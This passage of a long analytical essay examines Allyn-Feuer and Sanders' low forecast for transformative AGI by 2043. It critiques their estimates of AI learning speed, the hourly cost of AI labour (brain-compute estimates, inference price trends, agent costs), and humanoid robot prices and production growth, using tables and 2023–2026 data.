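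Research needs less physical practice than most jobs. People can do it after about 20 years of experience, and Christiano estimated that AI working ten times as fast could gain the same experience in two years, even without practicing in parallel. AIs that do research could then speed up the automation of everything else.

### Feedback from the real world

Sanders accepted most of this, but he thought that AI would still have to wait for results from the real world, however many copies were running. AlphaZero could practise so quickly because a computer can represent a board game exactly and can tell who has won. Simulated streets, by contrast, differ from real ones, and companies pay test drivers and other staff to judge whether a self-driving car did the right thing. That is partly why they had to send out fleets to drive millions of miles. Training also has to be sequential when an AI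 must see the consequences of one action before it can choose the next.

Progress since 2023 fits this explanation well. AI has improved fastest in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check an answer within seconds. Self-driving cars, by contrast, needed years on real roads.

But Christiano objected, with good reason, to using driving as evidence here. He thought self-driving cars had struggled mainly because nobody had algorithms that learn as people do, and the second step assumes that such algorithms exist. An AI that learned like a person could learn to drive after some tens of hours in one car. The slow progress of self-driving can justify a low probability for either the algorithms or fast learning, but a forecaster who counts it fully against both will make the combined probability too low. Without driving, the case for the 40% rests mostly on jobs such as making soufflés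 and giving swimming lessons, which nobody had yet tried to teach to an AI with human-like learning.

### When the learning starts

Sanders conceded that this step is "heavily entangled" with when AGI arrives. The table shows how much faster than a person an AI would have to learn in order to finish before January 1, 2043.

| Learning starts at the end of | Years left | Speed-up for a 20-year skill | Speed-up for a 30-year skill |
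|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 2032 | 10 | 2 times | 3 times |
| 2038 | 4 | 5 times | 7.5 times |
| 2040 | 2 | 10 times | 15 times |

Christiano's tenfold reduction would be enough in every case except a 30-year skill that AI starts to learn at the end of 2040. If learning starts by 2032, even a threefold reduction would be enough. Recent progress in language models makes suitable algorithms more likely and also makes them likely to arrive earlier, which would leave more time for learning.

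A single probability of 40% can't show how the chance of success depends on when the AI starts learning. Christiano restated the step as a delay, and guessed that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders might mean a 10% chance of less than 1 year, 40% of 1 to 10 years, 30% of 10 to 20 years, and 20% of more than 20 years. On those figures, an AI that starts learning ten years before the deadline has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and one that starts a year before has a 10% chance. Christiano expected the learning to take less than two years unless parallel practice worked surprisingly badly. With a delay that short, the step would hardly matter unless AGI arrived after 2040. This disagreement is much easier to see when forecasters estimate the length of the delay than when they estimate whether AI will "learn faster than humans".

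### Learning on the job

Even a fully trained AI would have to adapt to each workplace. Fischer warned that every hospital is different, and that an algorithm that works in one may fail in many others. The paper gives the everyday example of a manager explaining how to restock shelves. Like any new employee, an AI has to listen to the explanation and ask its questions in order.

An AI could save time afterwards, because developers could pass what one copy had learned to every other copy in the company. They would have to do this without damaging what the AI already knew, which is a long-standing difficulty in continual learning, the study of how AI can keep learning after its initial training.

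Waymo's expansion gives a rough idea of how well one skill carries over to new places. The project began in 2009 and opened its first public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020. It reached three more cities by 2024 and 14 in total by September 2026, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In early July 2026, Waymo was still preparing to drive without a human specialist in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. By early September, it had begun admitting the public in all three.

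These dates depend only partly on learning. Waymo also needs cars, maps and permission to operate, and its engineers do much of the adapting. Still, it would not be opening so many cities so quickly if its cars had to learn to drive from scratch in each one. London and Singapore, where it plans to operate next, will be harder because traffic there keeps to the left. A fast start there would be the kind of evidence that Sanders said would raise his forecast for AGI.

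## Whether AI labour can cost less than a set hourly rate

An AI that learned every job in time would not be transformative AGI if it cost more than the workers it replaced. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of meeting the cost condition at 16%, the lowest of their ten probabilities. They derive this figure from a small calculation, unlike the 60% for algorithms or the 40% for fast learning, so readers can repeat it and change the inputs.

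### What the $25 has to cover

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit of $25 an hour high partly to keep disputes about wages out of the forecast. They also thought twenty years of economic growth might make $25 in today's money a much more common wage. The limit is still generous, because they estimate that AI would have to cost about $10 an hour to undercut well-paid office workers and about $1 to undercut the world's median worker.

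Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that inference, training and a robot body might each take up about $8 of the $25 an hour. The training cost per hour depends on how many hours the trained AI works. Even if computing became 100,000 times cheaper, their highest estimate for training an AGI would still be $700 billion, which adds $10 an hour when spread over 70 billion hours of work.

When calculating the 16%, however, the paper compares the whole $25 with the cost of inference alone, which leaves nothing for training or robots. This doesn't change the 16%, because of how the paper divides up the possible costs, even though it seems to make the milestone too easy.

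### From the brain to an hourly price

The human brain is the only thing known to be capable of all human work, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start by estimating how much computing it does. Their estimate is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPS. They then work out what that much computing would have cost in 2023 on Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time. They assume that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour at scale, about half the lowest price that cloud companies were charging. A dollar an hour therefore buys 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS, and the lower brain estimate costs:

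10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = $250,000 an hour

The upper estimate costs $2.5 million. To reach $25, these prices would have to fall by four or five orders of magnitude.

Better chips could provide part of the fall in cost. The computing that a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that 15 years of progress would bring about a 38-fold improvement, leaving five years to manufacture the resulting chips. They think a tenfold or hundredfold improvement is most likely, and give small probabilities to much better and much worse results.

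Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that chips could provide the whole fall in cost, because electricity would become too expensive long before then. An H100 and its cooling use about 10 cents of electricity an hour. A machine with 10²¹ FLOPS needs a million H100s, so it would cost $100,000 an hour to power even if the chips were free. Physics limits how sharply a transistor can switch on and off at room temperature, which makes it hard to reduce the chips' energy use much. They are therefore at least 99% sure that if AGI as cheap as human labour exists by 2043, it will be because AGI needs far less computing than they think the brain does.

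They admit they don't know how much computing power AGI will need. The first AGIs could be much less efficient than the brain, since engineers have rarely matched what evolution has refined, such as muscles or photosynthesis. They could also be more efficient, since an AI that answers phones would not need to run a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, and computers can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors where a brain uses billions of neurons. They therefore consider ten levels of computing power, from 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less to 10²⁵ or more, and give each a 10% chance of being what AGI needs.

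Combining the ten levels of need with the five levels of hardware progress gives 50 possible prices. The table shows the six lowest levels of need. At the other four, the price is always more than $25.

| Computing needed (10% chance each) | Chips no better (2%) | 10 times better (50%) | 100 times (40%) | 1,000 times (6%) | 10,000 times (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOPS or less | $25 | $2.50 | 25¢ | 2.5¢ | 0.25¢ |
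| 10¹⁷ | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | 25¢ | 2.5¢ |
| 10¹⁸ | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | 25¢ |
| 10¹⁹ | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 10²⁰ | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 | $25 |
| 10²¹ | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 |

The probability of each price is the probability of its row times that of its column. If chips become ten times better, only the lowest level of need costs less than $25, which contributes 50% × 10% = 5%. If they become a hundred times better, the two lowest levels do, which contributes 40% × 20% = 8%. The last two columns add 1.8% and 0.8%. The total probability of a price below $25 is therefore 15.6%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders round to 16%.

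### Prices of exactly $25

Five of the prices in the table are exactly $25, with a combined probability of 10%. Counting them as successes raises the result from 15.6% to 25.6%, and the probability of the whole chain from 0.4% to 0.6%. The paper's own table rounds most of these prices up to $30, which may be why they were counted as failures.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the cost has to fall by at least five orders of magnitude, but this description of the target doesn't settle which result is right. A fall of five orders would bring a starting cost of $250,000 down to $2.50, and the chance of a price that low or lower is 15.6%. It would bring a starting cost of $2.5 million down to $25, for which the chance is 25.6%.

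The omitted costs give a better reason to prefer the lower figure. If training and a robot body use up part of the $25, an inference cost of exactly $25 is too high. They might leave $8 or $15 for inference, and either limit gives the same 15.6%, because no price in the table lies between $2.50 and $25. For a desk job that needs no robot, with training spread over a huge number of hours, nearly all of the $25 is available for inference, so the choice between the two figures is much closer.

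The table below shows how the result changes with the limit.

| Limit on inference cost | Chance of a price below the limit | Chance of a price at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 an hour | 5.8% | 15.6% |
| $25 | 15.6% | 25.6% |
| $250 | 25.6% | 35.6% |
| $2,500 | 35.6% | 45.6% |

A tenfold change in the limit moves the result by about ten percentage points, because each order of magnitude of computing need has a 10% chance. Real prices would not come in steps of ten, so each level can be spread evenly over the order of magnitude around it. This gives about 16% for a limit of $8, 18% for $15 and 21% for $25.

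The choice of $25 an hour affects the forecast much less than the estimate of how much computing AGI will need. In the original table, the probability would be about 6% at $1 an hour, the rate for the median worker, and about 26% at $120 an hour, the rate for an American software engineer. The probability for the full chain would then be 0.15% or 0.64%, respectively.

### How much computing the brain does

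Ajeya Cotra's forecast used a much lower estimate of the brain's computing power. She assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, each passing on a signal about once a second, and counted each signal as one operation. With a tenfold margin, that gives 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make two corrections that together raise the estimate by a factor of about 100,000.

The smaller one is a factor of about 100. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and they argue that it also computes when it does not fire. In their view, counting only the signals is like measuring a computer file by counting the 1s and ignoring the 0s.

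The other is a factor of about 1,000, because a real neuron is much more complicated than the simple units that AI researchers call neurons. Their main evidence is *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020), which trained networks to imitate a neuron from the brain's cortex. Accurate imitation took seven layers. *In the Spotlight*, a page from the three researchers' centre, ELSC, gives the size as about 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one real one. The networks imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron, though, and not recordings from living tissue, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe it.

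A network's size shows how hard the task was for that kind of network, but a better design might need far fewer parameters. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, gave their artificial neuron several memories that fade at different speeds, as a real neuron's internal state does. They tested it on the same simulated neuron, using Beniaguev and colleagues' standard of accuracy. The earlier network had needed about 10 million parameters, and theirs needed about 53,000. A second version, which first adds up signals from neighbouring synapses, needed about 8,000.

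That greatly affects the brain estimate. Suppose the imitation uses every parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, and the brain has 10¹¹ neurons. The estimate for the whole brain is then 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS with 10 million parameters per neuron, close to the paper's upper figure, but less than 2 × 10¹⁸ with 8,000. This rough calculation suggests that most of the thousandfold correction came from the choice of network.

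Even the smaller figure may be too high, because an AI might not have to imitate neurons so closely. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compares four ways of estimating how much computing would be enough to match the brain. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be necessary. At the 2023 chip price, 10¹⁵ FLOPS costs $2.50 an hour. Carlsmith cautioned that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

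*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) compares the problem to building a bridge. If an old bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to bridge that river, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, the amount of computing the brain does is enough in principle to match its abilities, but developers could need much less, or much more if their software is poor.

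### What existing AI suggests about the brain

Paul Christiano objected that the paper's estimate doesn't fit what AI can already do. By that estimate, matching the part of the brain that handles vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. Yet by 2023 AI had matched people on a range of visual tests, and he knew of no visual task where it seemed that far behind.

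Carlsmith compares the brain with EfficientNet-B2, a network that needs about 10⁹ operations to classify an image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that speed the network would use 10¹⁰ FLOPS. If the brain performs 10²⁰ FLOPS and uses a thousandth of that to recognise images, it uses 10¹⁷ FLOPS for the task, ten million times as much as the network.

The comparison is loose. The network sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, while people recognise far more, and it makes mistakes no person would make. The visual parts of the brain also help with movement and learning. Carlsmith allows for these differences by assuming that fully human performance would take 10 to 1,000 times as much computing as the network. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives between 10¹³ and about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. He calls some of his inputs very made-up, but they would have to be wrong by several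 more orders of magnitude for the estimate to reach 10²⁰ FLOPS.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had never claimed that AI must simulate neurons precisely, and that AI was already far better than people at some tasks. Their range of possible computing needs extends well below their estimate for the brain and equally far above it, so the estimate still determines how much of the range is affordable. The next table shows the chance of a price below $25 when the ten levels, still equally likely, all move down together.

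| Computing needs moved down by | Cost step | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 0.4% |
| One order of magnitude | 26% | 0.6% |
| Three orders | 46% | 1.1% |
| Five orders | 66% | 1.6% |

Removing the correction for complicated neurons lowers the levels by three orders of magnitude, and centring them near Carlsmith's best guess lowers them by about five. Neither change would give Allyn-Feuer and Sanders a high forecast, since even setting the probability of the cost step to 100% raises the probability of the whole chain to only 2.5%. But even the smaller change contradicts their claim that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is below 1%.

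### The price of the same ability

Since 2023, AI companies have sold enough skilled work to allow a more direct comparison. They usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price for a million tokens of input fell from about $30 in early 2023 to less than 50 cents in early 2026. Prices ranged from one cent to $150.

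A lower price per token doesn't always make work cheaper, because many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the cost of running a whole test, including the extra tokens. Among the models that offered the best value between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The paper attributes about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

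Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The two trends are compatible because each year's best model costs more to run than the previous year's, while matching the previous year's performance becomes much cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* therefore argues that a high cost per use is a real problem at first but need not last.

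Whether the milestone is met therefore depends on when AGI arrives as well as on its first price. Suppose the first AI that can do nearly all human work costs $2,500 an hour. If the price falls fivefold a year, it will drop below $25 in about three years, so an AGI that arrived in 2039 could still meet the 2043 deadline. The table of 50 prices can't represent this fall in price because it treats the computing that AGI needs as a fixed unknown, although better algorithms have been reducing the computing needed for a given result every year.

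But prices may not keep falling so fast. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their scores on a set of very hard science questions and found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If AGI's price fell 1.7-fold a year, going from $2,500 to $25 would take almost nine years. Some of the recent savings can also happen only once, since competition can't reduce a seller's profit margin below zero.

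### What an hour of AI work costs

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, were becoming more expensive per hour of work. He used a METR chart that shows how long a task each agent can complete for a given amount of money. As with METR's time horizons, the hours are those a person would need, so if an agent costs $10 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $5, however quickly it finishes.

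At their best-value points, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. Agents became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and warned that AI might be able to do long tasks well before anyone could afford to use it for them. But he suspected that the figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older, more expensive model.

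Ord's method also overstates the cost because it uses the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost far less. He took this allowance from the chart and divided it by the length of task the agent can complete half the time. GPT-5 needed an allowance of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon of one to two hours, but when it succeeded at tasks of that length, the median cost was $1.29. For more recent agents, successful work near the limit of their abilities has typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and this share has not been rising. These figures cover only successes, and agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks. But at 3%, an agent could fail many times for each success and still cost less than a person.

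These low costs are also evidence against the paper's range of computing needs. At the 2023 chip price, $25 pays for an hour of computing at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. An AI that did an engineer's hour of work on those chips for less than $25 was using no more than the lowest of the ten levels. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a 10% chance on that level and a 50% chance on needing 10²¹ FLOPS or more. Newer chips provide more computing per dollar, but an AI that cost about $1 an hour would stay within the lowest level even if they provided 25 times as much.

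This applies only to work that AI can already do, and the remaining tasks may need far more computing. A robot carer, for example, would have to process video all day. But if programming takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computing in the paper's lower estimate for the brain, it would be surprising if the rest of human work took at least as much as a whole brain. Lowering the range by three orders of magnitude, which puts the probability of the cost step at 46%, now looks more reasonable than keeping the original range.

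### Paying for a finished job

Employers care about the cost of an acceptable result, including failed attempts and the time someone spends checking them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The index is the share of projects on which the AI's result is judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

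The index measures success, not cost, but a success rate has a large effect on cost. Take a project that a freelancer would finish in ten hours at $25 an hour, for $250. Suppose an AI attempt costs $20 in computing, and a person spends an hour, worth another $25, checking the result. If the client gives every project to the AI first and hires the freelancer when it fails, the average cost is:

| AI's success rate | AI attempt and checking | Freelancer for the failures | Average cost |
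|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $45 | $244 | $289 |
| 21% | $45 | $198 | $243 |
| 41.3% | $45 | $147 | $192 |
| 90% | $45 | $25 | $70 |

Trying the AI first costs more than hiring the freelancer if the AI's success rate is 2.5%, but saves almost a quarter of the freelancer's fee if it is 41.3%. For work like this, reliability limits the savings much more than the price of inference does. Making the computing free would save only another $20, while raising the success rate to 90% would save $122.

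The client could also ask the AI to try again. If each attempt had an independent 41.3% chance of success, an acceptable result would take 2.4 attempts on average and cost about $109, including checking. But failures on the same project are unlikely to be independent. An AI that cannot produce a certain kind of animation will probably fail at it every time, and the client will pay for each attempt.

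The milestone has this difficulty too. An AI that does 41% of projects for a few dollars does not work at $25 an hour across the economy, because it cannot do the others at any price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid the problem by making the cost step conditional on algorithms that can learn nearly all human work. Present prices are therefore informative about their 16% estimate, but not decisive.

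### Counting the hours that AI replaces

The cost per human-equivalent hour is an AI bill divided by the number of hours people would otherwise have worked. The bill is usually easy to find. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $25 per human-equivalent hour if the AI did the work of 12 people for eight hours, or $100 if it did the work of three. The report's figures don't show which is closer. Researchers may also ask AI to run checks and experiments that nobody would have paid a person to do, and these replace no human hours. Since list prices include the seller's profit, the work costs OpenAI less than $2,400.

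Some projects have at least a rough estimate of the hours. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the directing of the AI and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

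If "a whole team" means five people who each work 2,000 hours a year, a year of the team's work is 10,000 hours. The engineer still worked about 580 hours, so the AI replaced roughly 9,400, at about $13 each. If the project would have taken the same team two years, the cost falls to about $6 an hour, and if it would have taken two people one year, the cost rises to about $35. The result depends on a guess about how many hours the project would have taken without AI, because nobody did it that way. These figures also leave out the supporting team's hours, which would raise the cost of each replaced hour.

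A rewrite also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. In software engineering ("SWE") work of this kind, an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until it passes them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that in March 2026, on a budget equal to a person's pay, AI had a 50% chance of completing such tasks if they would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. The tasks had to be much shorter for AI to have a 90% chance.

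The author had also set an AI to work on two very large programming projects. It did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work, but the code was poor. The author had spent one to two hours writing instructions, and still had to remind the AI of its priorities and stop it from finishing too early. This should not count as three to twelve months of a good engineer's time, since a good engineer would have written code that others could maintain. If someone later spends a month cleaning up the code, that month should be subtracted from the total.

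Counting human-equivalent hours can understate the value of AI labour because it ignores how early the work is finished. GitHub had its new software in less than four months instead of a year or more, and a company might gladly pay extra for that. The count can also overstate the value of poor work, unless someone subtracts the repairs.

A fairer measure would compare the full cost of a result, including failed attempts, supervision and repairs, with what a person would charge for work of the same standard. Forecasters would still need a rule for averaging over jobs, because an AI could average $13 an hour across a company but cost $350 an hour on the hardest tasks. They would have to say whether "nearly all" tasks includes those.

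Two careful people could easily disagree by a factor of three about what an hour of AI work costs. In the paper's calculation, a factor of three changes the probability by only about five percentage points, so a vague definition distorts the forecast much less than a poor estimate of how much computing AGI needs. The vague definition could cause more trouble in 2043, when somebody has to decide whether AI has met the milestone.

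## Whether capable robots will be cheap and numerous enough

For physical work, the $25 an hour has to cover a robot as well as computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance that capable robots will be affordable and numerous enough by 2043, assuming AI can already learn human work quickly and run cheaply. They also count the step as met if transformative AGI does not need robots.

### What AI could do without a body

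Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine an AI that is as capable as a person, costs $25 an hour and exists only in data centres. It could operate heavy machinery and take over jobs that people do entirely on computers, but only those that pay more than $25 an hour, and few jobs do. It wouldn't give everyone a personal assistant. People can already hire a human assistant, who can also run errands, for $25 an hour or less, and most don't.

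This argument works only if AI costs about $25 an hour, which doesn't fit the paper's own cost estimate. Inference costs $2.50 an hour or less in every combination of hardware and computing needs that the paper counts as cheap enough. AI at that price could undercut most office workers in rich countries, and many people who would never pay $25 for an assistant might pay $2.50. AI without a body would probably change the economy much more than it does in the example.

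The contest's definition still requires robots, because an AI that can't cook, build or nurse doesn't do "nearly all" valuable tasks. Someone who cares mainly about economic upheaval could reasonably treat the robot step as optional, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to set its probability to 100%. That raises the probability of the whole chain from 0.4% to 0.7%.

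Their standard for robots is high. Robots that run warehouses and shops with almost no staff would not be enough on their own. Neither would robots that can do most manual jobs but cost more than low-paid workers.

### Ten dollars an hour

In the paper's example, $10 of the $25 an hour goes to the robot's body and $15 to computing. A $200,000 robot that works for 20,000 hours before it wears out costs $10 an hour.

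Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their estimate of a robot's lifetime on the lifetimes of other machines. Tractors last 4,000 to 10,000 hours, long-haul trucks about 12,000, and computer-controlled milling machines about 30,000. They warn that robots will be a less mature technology in 2043 than these machines are now, and might wear out sooner. They base the price on robots from Boston Dynamics, which was selling its four-legged Spot for $75,000. Its human-shaped robot, Atlas, was about three times as large and had about three times as many independently moving joints, so they guessed that it would cost around $200,000. Better hands could make it more expensive.

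The full cost of the body per human-equivalent hour also depends on repairs and speed:

(purchase price + lifetime repairs) ÷ (working hours × speed compared with a person)

The table leaves out repairs and assumes that the robot works as fast as a person.

| Purchase price | Lasts 5,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 20,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4 | $2 | $1 | 67¢ |
| $50,000 | $10 | $5 | $2.50 | $1.67 |
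| $200,000 | $40 | $20 | $10 | $6.67 |

If repairs over a robot's life cost half as much as the robot, every figure rises by half. If the robot works at half a person's speed, every figure doubles. For a cheap robot, human labor can cost more than the machine. Suppose a technician who earns $30 an hour spends one hour on a robot for every ten hours it works. That adds $3 an hour, while a $20,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours itself costs $1 an hour.

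### Forty million robots a year

The paper considers a world in which AI does the work of only 10% of human workers. That is 500 million people each working 2,000 hours a year, or a trillion hours in total. If 80% of those hours need a robot, robots must work 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasts 20,000 working hours, factories would have to make 40 million robots a year.

That is eight times the roughly 5 million robots now at work in factories (The Robot Report, *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide*, 2026). Companies installed around 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024 (Kitson, *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*, 2026).

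Once enough robots are in service, factories would need to make 40 million a year to replace those that wear out. At that rate, the time needed to build the full fleet depends on how many hours each robot works. If robots ran almost around the clock, for 8,000 hours a year, a fleet of 100 million could do 800 billion hours of work a year, and building it would take two and a half years. If they worked only a human shift of 2,000 hours a year, the same work would require 400 million robots, which would take ten years to build. To finish by January 2043, production would have to reach 40 million a year by mid-2040 in the first case and by the start of 2033 in the second.

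The figure of 40 million also depends on how long the robots last and how fast they work. If they lasted 5,000 hours, factories would have to make 160 million a year, and if the robots also worked at half a person's speed, factories would have to make 320 million.

### Whether better AI makes up for worse bodies

Christiano objected that how good the robots need to be depends on how capable the AI is. He later explained that only an AI more capable than people could manage with existing robot bodies, and that he had assumed human-level AI would need cheap, human-like ones. He and Sanders therefore disagreed less about robots than it first seemed. Christiano thought it mattered more that AI could automate research, which would bring better robots sooner.

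Sanders doubted existing robots because they compare poorly with human bodies, which heal, last for decades, need little maintenance, use very little energy and have many kinds of built-in senses. He pointed out that plenty of people around the world would gladly operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone hires them. He suggested that if robot bodies were good enough, companies would already be using them with human operators.

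In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives another explanation for why remote operation is rare. Binder argues that remote-controlled machines can do skilled work, but employers still had to pay an operator, so using them made sense only where a person could not be present. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control.

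This doesn't fully answer Sanders, because his operators would earn far less than the workers they replaced. A robot that cost $10 an hour, with a $1-an-hour operator, would easily undercut a $25-an-hour warehouse worker. But such an arrangement could fail for reasons other than the robot's body, since a remote operator sees through cameras, feels little or nothing, and may have to cope with a delay. An AI built into the robot could avoid the delay and use every sensor directly. The rarity of remote operation is therefore stronger evidence against the combination of robot, connection and human operator than against the body alone.

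Binder also thinks that AI can get by with simple hands. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers, and a factory designed for machines could mount each tool directly on a robot's arm. These are good reasons not to demand a perfect copy of the human hand, but they apply less well to the homes, hospitals and building sites where robots would have to work among people and handle things made for human fingers. They also don't answer Sanders's point about durability, because an amputee who farms with a hook still has a body that lasts for decades.

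### What humanoid robots cost and do in 2026

Humanoid robots are already much cheaper than the $200,000 in the paper's example, but the cheapest ones do little work. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Noetix's Bumi costs less than $1,600. Daily Maverick quotes the market research firm Counterpoint saying that products like Bumi are designed for interaction and mobility "rather than the capability of completing structured and unstructured tasks". Tesla is aiming for a price of $20,000 for its full-size Optimus.

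Sales revenue gives a better idea of what customers pay. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and took in about $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, since some of the revenue may have come from other products. According to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, Smart Analytics Global forecasts that the whole industry will ship almost 60,000 robots and take in $1.6 billion in 2026. That averages about $27,000 per robot.

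A $31,000 robot would cost $10 an hour if it lasted just 3,100 hours, about a year and a half of full-time human work. If such robots could do a person's work, the price of the body would hardly be an obstacle.

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing very quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, and projected more than 50,000 for the full year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a Chinese news report of Counterpoint's figures, puts the total at more than 38,000 by the end of September. Other counts for the first half differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers.

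Few of these robots replace manual workers. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, performances, research or collecting training data. About 19% were for service and guidance, such as in shops with no staff. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing for 5%, or roughly 4,000 robots together. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

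TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two breakdowns may differ partly because "commercial" can include a robot that a shopping centre rents to dance for customers. Estimating how much labour robots replace requires the narrower categories.

In a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, describes impressive pilot projects with humanoids but says most uses are specialised and "often require human teleoperation", or remote control by a person. It lists high training and maintenance costs, safety standards and the lack of a strong business case as obstacles, particularly in industry. The federation counted only about 7,000 sales in 2025, because it limited the count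 to professional robots taller than 140 centimetres. Institutions and companies bought most of these to help develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026).

AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and UBTECH, another Chinese maker, raised its 2026 shipment target for its industrial Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. But shipments and targets don't show how often a robot finishes a task in an unfamiliar building, how well its hands work, or how many hours it runs before it wears out. Lifespan has a large effect on cost. A $31,000 robot costs $1.55 an hour if it lasts 20,000 hours and $31 an hour if it lasts 1,000.

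Robots' need for human operators is also ambiguous evidence for this step. If a robot does a job well under a person's control but not under its own software, its body is already good enough for that job. The 60% is already conditional on better AI, so a forecaster who lowers it because of poor control software counts the same weakness twice. Bodies that break too often, or hands that fail even under skilled human control, are valid reasons to lower it.

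### How fast production could grow

Going from 50,000 humanoid robots a year to 40 million is an 800-fold increase, or almost ten doublings. Several quite different growth rates would reach that level by 2043.

| Production doubles every | Years to reach 40 million a year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 | 2031 |
| 12 months | 9.6 | 2036 |
| 18 months | 14.5 | 2041 |
| 24 months | 19.3 | 2045 |

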